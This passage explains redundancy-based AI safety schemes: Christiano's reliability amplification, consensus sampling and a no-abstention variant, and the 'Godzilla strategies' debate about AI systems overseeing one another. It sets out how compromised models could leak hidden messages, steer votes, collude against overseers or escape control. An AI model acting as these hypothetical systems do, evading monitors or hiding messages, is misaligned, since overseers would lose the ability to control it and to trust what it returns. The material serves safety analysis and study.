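2. Let them discuss the problem, after which each proposes an action.
3. Let each agent approve as many of the three proposals as it likes.
4. Choose at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

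For ε = 1%, two or more of the agents are adversarial 0.03% of the time, and Christiano treats those cases as lost. Exactly one is adversarial 2.9% of the time. If the system then picked a proposal at random, it would pick the bad one a third of the time, and the overall failure probability would still be about 1%. The gain therefore depends on how well the two aligned agents recognise good proposals. The failure probability falls to 0.03%, as in ordinary TMR, if the bad proposal never wins against them, but only to 0.32% if it wins 10% of the time. Christiano hoped that even a small advantage over chance would be enough, since the procedure can be repeated.

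Plain redundant computation is easier because correct copies return identical results. Christiano gives an example with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks one of the hundred at random. Two good agents will rarely pick the same answer. If they can't agree on one afterwards, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the good ones, and no procedure can reduce the probability of failure below 1%.

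Voting on a series of decisions is harder still. Three good agents may have three different plans, and a vote on the first action commits the group to one of them. If only the agent that proposed that plan understands it, the group depends on that single agent from then on. The agents therefore have to develop a joint plan that any of them could continue.

Christiano also assumes that the agents have roughly equal abilities. An adversarial agent that is much cleverer than the other two might persuade them, or steer the choice between their proposals towards one with a flaw that neither can foresee. If the components voted without communicating, a more intelligent one would still have only one vote, but discussion can give it more influence than that.

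Finally, discussion takes time that the agents would otherwise spend on the task, so the procedure makes the system less capable. Suppose that a round of building multiplies the failure probability by 10, and a round of reliability amplification divides it by about 3.2. Two rounds of amplification then cancel the increase in failure probability from one round of building. The scheme makes progress only if a round of building adds more capability than two rounds of amplification remove. Christiano considered this plausible but far from certain.

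Like any majority vote, the procedure makes failure more likely on inputs where an agent usually fails. Christiano left such inputs to a separate problem, which he called *security amplification*. The most serious objection is that it is then unclear what would make an agent fail at random, with a small probability ε that does not depend on the input. Random sampling could cause such failures, as it causes slips in arithmetic, but a harmful goal acquired in training could not, because all three agents would be copies of the same model and would share it.

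### How consensus sampling works

Kalai and colleagues address harm that no one can detect by inspecting an answer, such as a hidden message or a well-concealed security hole. Their method, *consensus sampling*, compares how likely each model was to produce a given answer, instead of asking the models to judge each other's answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model that hides a message in its text gives that text a much higher probability than ordinary models do.

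The designer chooses two numbers. The first, s, is how many of the k models the designer assumes to be safe, and the second, R, is the maximum number of attempts. Each attempt has three steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer y from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Return y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all k.

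If R attempts produce no accepted answer, the system abstains.

Take one safe and one compromised model, with s = 1. They can return A or B, which are harmless, or X, which is unsafe.

| Answer | Safe model | Compromised model | Chance of acceptance | Returned in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 67% | 30% |
| B | 39.9% | 20% | 67% | 20% |
| X | 0.1% | 50% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

A system that picked one of the two models at random would return X 25% of the time. Consensus sampling returns X in 0.1% of attempts and nothing in 49.9%. With up to five attempts per request (R = 5), the system abstains on 3.1% of requests and returns X on 0.19%.

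The last column of the table follows from a cancellation. The chance of drawing y is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying it by the chance of acceptance leaves the average of the s smallest. With two models and s = 1, this is simply the smaller of the two values, so the compromised model gains nothing by making X more likely. In general, the average of the s smallest values for an answer is never more than the average over any fixed group of s models, including the s safest. Adding this up over all unsafe answers and all R attempts gives

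P(unsafe answer) ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models.

If three of five models each have a risk of one in a million and R is 20, the system returns an unsafe answer on at most 20 requests in a million, even if an attacker fully controls the other two. The bound holds for each prompt, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing the prompt unless that prompt also makes the safe models unsafe. The bound doesn't require the models to be independent or anyone to define which answers are unsafe.

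The factor R limits where the bound is useful. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Kalai (2025) mentions models with perhaps a 5% chance of being jailbroken. A factor of 10 raises the bound to about 50%, which guarantees almost nothing. The method is better suited to harms that a safe model would practically never cause by accident, such as a planted security hole.

The bound also limits unsafe answers as a share of all requests rather than as a share of the answers users receive. Suppose the compromised model in the example always returns X. The two models' outputs then overlap so little that, with R = 5, the system abstains on 99.5% of requests. It returns X on the remaining 0.5%, as the bound allows, so every answer users receive is unsafe. A sudden rise in abstentions is therefore a reason to distrust the answers that still get through.

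Kalai and colleagues also show that the system behaves as if it drew R answers from the safe models alone, and the unsafe models could then affect only which of these it returns or whether it abstains. This is a choice among R + 1 options, so one response can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of secret information. With R = 7, that is three bits. A random 16-digit number contains about 53 bits, so leaking it would take at least 18 responses. The limit applies to each response, so the total amount that can leak grows as users send more requests.

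### Abstention and overlap

Let Z be the probability that one attempt returns an answer, which is 50.1% for the models in the table. The system abstains with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. A larger R makes abstention rarer but weakens the bound on unsafe answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method improves on this trade-off in the worst case.

Z depends on the *overlap* between the safe models. For two models, the overlap is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of the two probabilities they give that answer. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never give the same answer. With three models, two of them safe and with an overlap of 0.2, the system abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ, whatever the third model does. Reducing this limit to below 1% takes 44 attempts, and the bound on unsafe answers is then 44 times the safe models' average risk. The limit on abstention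 requires a majority of the models to be safe. If only a minority is safe, the bound on unsafe answers still holds, but the other models can make the system abstain on every request.

Long answers are a serious difficulty because overlap depends on exact wording. Two safe models might differ only in how often they use particular synonyms. At each choice between two words, the first model might pick one word 60% of the time, and the second might pick that same word 40% of the time. Their overlap would be 80% for a text with one such choice, 4.4% for 100 choices, and about 2 in 10 billion for 1,000 choices, even though their answers would always have the same meaning. Kalai and colleagues point out that real models may overlap more, since a model that starts with one convention tends to stick to it. But they also cite experiments in which models had little overlap even when trained in the same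 way.

Separate training makes a shared flaw less likely but also reduces overlap, a conflict that does not arise in ordinary voting on short answers. One suggestion is to have different large models write short hints, which a small, more trustworthy model turns into the final answer. The large models would influence the content, while the small model would keep the wording similar. Kalai and colleagues leave this to future work. Their experiments use synthetic distributions and generated images.

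### A version that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often to be practical, and that colluding models can make it fail by giving very low probabilities to safe answers. The paper's alternative, *reliable consensus sampling*, makes the same R attempts but keeps a record of the rejected answers. If all attempts fail, it selects up to s answers that came closest to acceptance. For each of these answers, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models gave, then returns the answer with the highest sum.

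In the simulations, the experimenters based the safe models on the output distributions of three Qwen models and created the unsafe ones by distorting those distributions. The results below for the two methods are averaged over several settings, and the figures for answers from unsafe models are calculated by subtraction.

| Unsafe models | Method | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | No answer |
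|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority | Original | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| A minority | Modified | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Half | Original | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% |
| Half | Modified | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Colluding | Original | 1.5% | 15.6% | 82.9% |
| Colluding | Modified | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* presents this as a fivefold increase in safety, but its "safe rate" counts every abstention as a failure. Per request, the modified method returned about twice as many answers from unsafe models, both with an ordinary minority and under collusion. However, a larger share of the answers it returned came from safe models. With an ordinary minority the share was 83%, compared with 72% for the original method, and under collusion it was 68%, compared with 9%. The original method is preferable where a dangerous answer is worse than none, and the modified method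 where the user needs an answer in any case. Neither column measures harm directly, because an unsafe model can return the same harmless answer as a safe one.

Cui and colleagues also prove a bound for their method, which is the original bound plus an extra term equal to the probability that all R attempts fail times the chance that the fallback answer is unsafe. They call this term negligible when R is large enough. But the probability that all R attempts fail equals the original method's abstention rate, so the term is negligible only when the original method rarely abstains, and in their simulations it abstained most of the time.

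For example, safe model 1 returns A and safe model 2 returns B, each 99.9% of the time, and both return X otherwise. A third, compromised model always returns X. With s = 2 and R = 5, the original method abstains on 99.5% of requests and returns X on 0.5%. In the modified method, A and B have no chance of acceptance, because two of the three models never return them. X has a small chance of acceptance, so it ranks first whenever it appears among the five draws. It also wins the final comparison, because the compromised model gives it a probability of 100%. X appears among the five draws on 87% of requests, so the modified method returns it that often, even though two of the three models are safe.

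Cui and colleagues add a feedback step. When someone later finds that an answer was unsafe, the system identifies the model that gave that answer the highest probability and stops using that model for similar tasks. In the simulations, about 90% of the models identified this way were unsafe. The feedback step can't help against hidden messages or security holes that nobody discovers, which are the harms consensus sampling was designed to address.

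### The dispute over AI systems that check one another

Consensus sampling uses only the models' probabilities. Many other proposals rely on the models' judgement, for example by having one AI system oversee another or having two of them debate. In *Godzilla Strategies*, John Wentworth compares such plans to sending one giant monster to fight a bigger one and expecting Tokyo to survive. Researchers have discussed specific ways these plans could fail, such as one system growing much stronger than the other, or the two colluding at people's expense. Wentworth argues that solving all the known problems would not make a plan safe, because the first unforeseen problem would leave people with one or two powerful systems out of control and no way to recover.

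Critics replied that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Computer memory corrects its own errors, and data centres keep several copies of every file. Wentworth answered that error correction rests on a mature mathematical theory, and that he would be much more optimistic about AI oversight if alignment had an equally solid theory. His answer fits the history of redundant hardware, where engineers could describe the faults they expected. It is a weaker objection to consensus sampling, whose bound holds however the unsafe models behave, although the method still requires some safe models.

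Another reply was that extra safeguards make it less likely that all of them fail at once, unless their failures are perfectly correlated. Wentworth objected that this is true only if a safeguard can't cause harm itself. Each position is right for some designs. Suppose an AI system attempts something harmful 1% of the time, and a monitor misses a fifth of these attempts. If the monitor can only block actions, the risk falls to 0.2%. If it also has tools and a 1% chance of misusing them, the total risk is about 1.2%, higher than the 1% risk without a monitor.

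Some critics argued that people would benefit from competition between AI systems, just as customers do better when companies compete for them than under a monopoly, and small states do better when several great powers want their support. On this view, using two different systems need not increase total AI power, because the alternative is two copies of the same system, and people could reward whichever system proved more helpful. Wentworth doubted that human support would matter much to systems well above human ability, just as a fly has little influence on a fight between monsters. Both positions can be correct at different levels of AI capability.

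Others would start with systems weak enough for people to understand and let each generation help check a slightly stronger one. In *Utilizing AI for alignment*, one of Wentworth's critics notes that alignment researchers already use AI whenever they search the web. Wentworth objected to a long chain of overseers because every link is one more thing that can break. Defenders of the idea proposed many interlinked chains, so that a single broken link would do little damage. This redundancy works only if the same weakness does not break the corresponding link in every chain.

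Another proposal is to build many powerful systems in the hope that some turn out aligned. A reply in *Sufficiently many Godzillas as an alignment strategy* warns that a mixture of aligned and misaligned systems could lead to war between them, which might be worse for people than a single misaligned system. A blog post, *“Redundant” AI alignment*, uses a simple model to examine whether the other systems could stop one that goes out of control. In the model, they succeed if their combined strength exceeds that system's strength. If M systems cooperate, their combined strength is the sum of their individual strengths divided by Mᶜ, where c measures how badly they work together. Four systems of strength 1 can stop one of strength 3 if they cooperate perfectly (c = 0). If c = ½, their combined strength is only 2, and the stronger system escapes. If c is 1 or more, cooperating doesn't help, and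 only the strongest system can escape. Adding more systems then doesn't reduce the risk, and increases it if stronger systems are more likely to go out of control.

The post also describes simulations in which each system had on average a 5% chance of going out of control. With 200 systems of fairly similar strength, the estimated risk of an escape was very probably below 1%. When the systems' strengths had drifted far apart, a risk above 10% remained quite likely even with 200 systems. These estimates depend on inputs the author chose by judgement. The model also assumes that strengths are independent and that only the loyal systems cooperate, so it leaves out cases where several errant systems hide their intentions and act together.
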